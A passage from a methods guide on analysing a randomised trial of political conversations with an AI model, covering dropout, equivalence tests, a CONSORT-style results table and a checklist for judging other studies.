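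The evaluator counts everyone in the arm they were assigned to, even if they skipped most of the chats. People who answered no final survey are harder to include. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a chatbot trial that lost 32.7% of its participants within seven days. Its main analysis used a mixed-effects model, which kept all 254 people with a valid baseline, including those with no later score. This works well if people's recorded answers explain why they left, but it can't correct for dropout caused by anger that nobody measured. Guingrich and Graziano analysed only people who finished. They had preregistered this approach, so they did not choose it after seeing the results, but preregistration does not remove any bias from dropout.

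A simple calculation can show how much dropout could matter. Political talk raised mood by an estimated 0.5 points among the 75% who stayed. For the average effect on everyone to reach −2, the effect x on those who left would have to satisfy:

0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × x = −2, so x = −9.5

Political talk would have to lower mood by 9.5 points among the people who left. That is possible, but it would be a very large effect for a few short chats a week.

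### Supporting a claim of no meaningful effect

The p-value of 0.40 for mood doesn't show that political talk left mood unchanged. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result.

An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, stresses that researchers should choose and justify that size before seeing the data. The evaluator has already set it at two points in either direction. The estimated effect on mood is 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.6, so the 90% interval is:

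0.5 ± 1.645 × 0.6 = −0.5 to 1.5

The whole interval lies between −2 and 2, so the evaluator can report that political talk had no meaningful effect on average mood. The test uses a 90% interval because it combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a two-point fall and one against a two-point rise. Correcting for three outcomes would widen the interval to about −0.8 to 1.8, which is still inside the margin.

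A result passes this kind of test only if its whole interval, not just the estimate, falls inside the margin. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) tested whether five safeguards in AI hiring, such as a right of appeal, mattered more to applicants when the system made more errors. The preset margin was ±0.05. For human involvement, the estimate of −0.046 was inside the margin, but the 90% interval ran from −0.067 to −0.025, so that safeguard failed. The other four passed. Only two would have passed with a margin of ±0.03, so passing a test proves little if the margin was chosen after seeing the data.

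Equivalence tests need slightly larger samples than ordinary significance tests. According to Lakens, ruling out effects of d = 0.1 or larger in either direction takes 1,713 people per arm without a baseline measure, compared with 1,570 to detect an effect of d = 0.1. Both figures assume 80% power, and the first also assumes that the true effect is zero. A baseline measure that correlates with the outcome at r = 0.7 reduces the 1,713 to about 870.

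Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) show how to state such a result in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For three months, they reduced the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. They found no measurable effect on eight preregistered outcomes, including affective polarization, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. On a thermometer with a standard deviation of 24 degrees, that would be about 3 degrees, so their result does not rule out an effect as large as the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found after moving hostile posts down people's feeds.

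### The results table

The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) sets out the minimum information that a report of a randomised trial should include. The evaluator first fills in the *CONSORT 2025 flow diagram* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) with how many people the study assessed, assigned, lost and analysed, with reasons. The main table then gives both the averages and the effects.

| Outcome (0 to 100) | Politics, before and after | Other topics, before and after | Effect (95% interval) | 90% interval | Conclusion |
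|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main** | | | | | |
| Warmth toward the other party | 26.8, 24.9 | 26.3, 26.4 | −1.9 (−3.1 to −0.7) | −2.9 to −0.9 | Colder |
| Identification with own party | 61.2, 62.9 | 61.6, 61.9 | +1.3 (0.1 to 2.5) | 0.3 to 2.3 | Inconclusive |
| Mood | 58.4, 58.9 | 58.0, 58.2 | +0.5 (−0.7 to 1.7) | −0.5 to 1.5 | No meaningful effect |
| **Secondary** | | | | | |
| Warmth toward own party | 74.0, 74.7 | 74.0, 74.1 | +0.6 (−0.4 to 1.6) | −0.2 to 1.4 | No meaningful effect |
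| Support for own party's position | 66.3, 67.0 | 65.8, 66.3 | +0.3 (−1.3 to 1.9) | −1.0 to 1.6 | No meaningful effect |

Talking about politics with the model made people colder toward the other party's voters. The evaluator can't say whether the effect reaches the two-point threshold, because the interval includes falls in warmth both smaller and larger than that. For identification, the evaluator can't conclude that there was an effect, because the result did not pass the Holm correction, although its 95% interval excludes zero. The evaluator also can't rule out an effect larger than two points, because the 90% interval extends beyond that threshold.

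A persuasion evaluation that measured only support for the party's position would have found no effect. At week 8, four weeks after the chats ended, the difference in warmth toward the other party was −0.6 points (90% interval −1.8 to 0.6), so any remaining effect was too small to matter by the evaluator's standard.

### Questions for judging someone else's study

| Question | A reason for doubt |
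|---|---|
| What did the comparison group do? | It did nothing, or the study had no comparison group |
| Whom did participants rate? | "The party", which could mean politicians or voters |
| Did the researchers check what the AI said? | They report only its instructions |
| Did they name the main outcomes in advance? | The registration lists many outcomes, or differs from the paper without explanation |
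| How many outcomes did they test? | They highlight one significant result out of ten and did not correct for the rest |
| Do they report warmth toward each side separately? | They give only the gap |
| Do they give averages before and after for every arm? | They give only differences or d |
| Who is missing from the analysis? | They excluded people after assignment, or checked only that dropout rates were equal |
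| Does "no effect" come with an interval and a preset margin? | It rests on p > 0.05 |
| Does a subgroup claim rest on a test of the difference? | The effect was significant in one group and not in the other |
| When did they measure the outcome? | Only minutes after the conversation |
| Did anyone do anything differently? | They describe a change in ratings as a change in behaviour |
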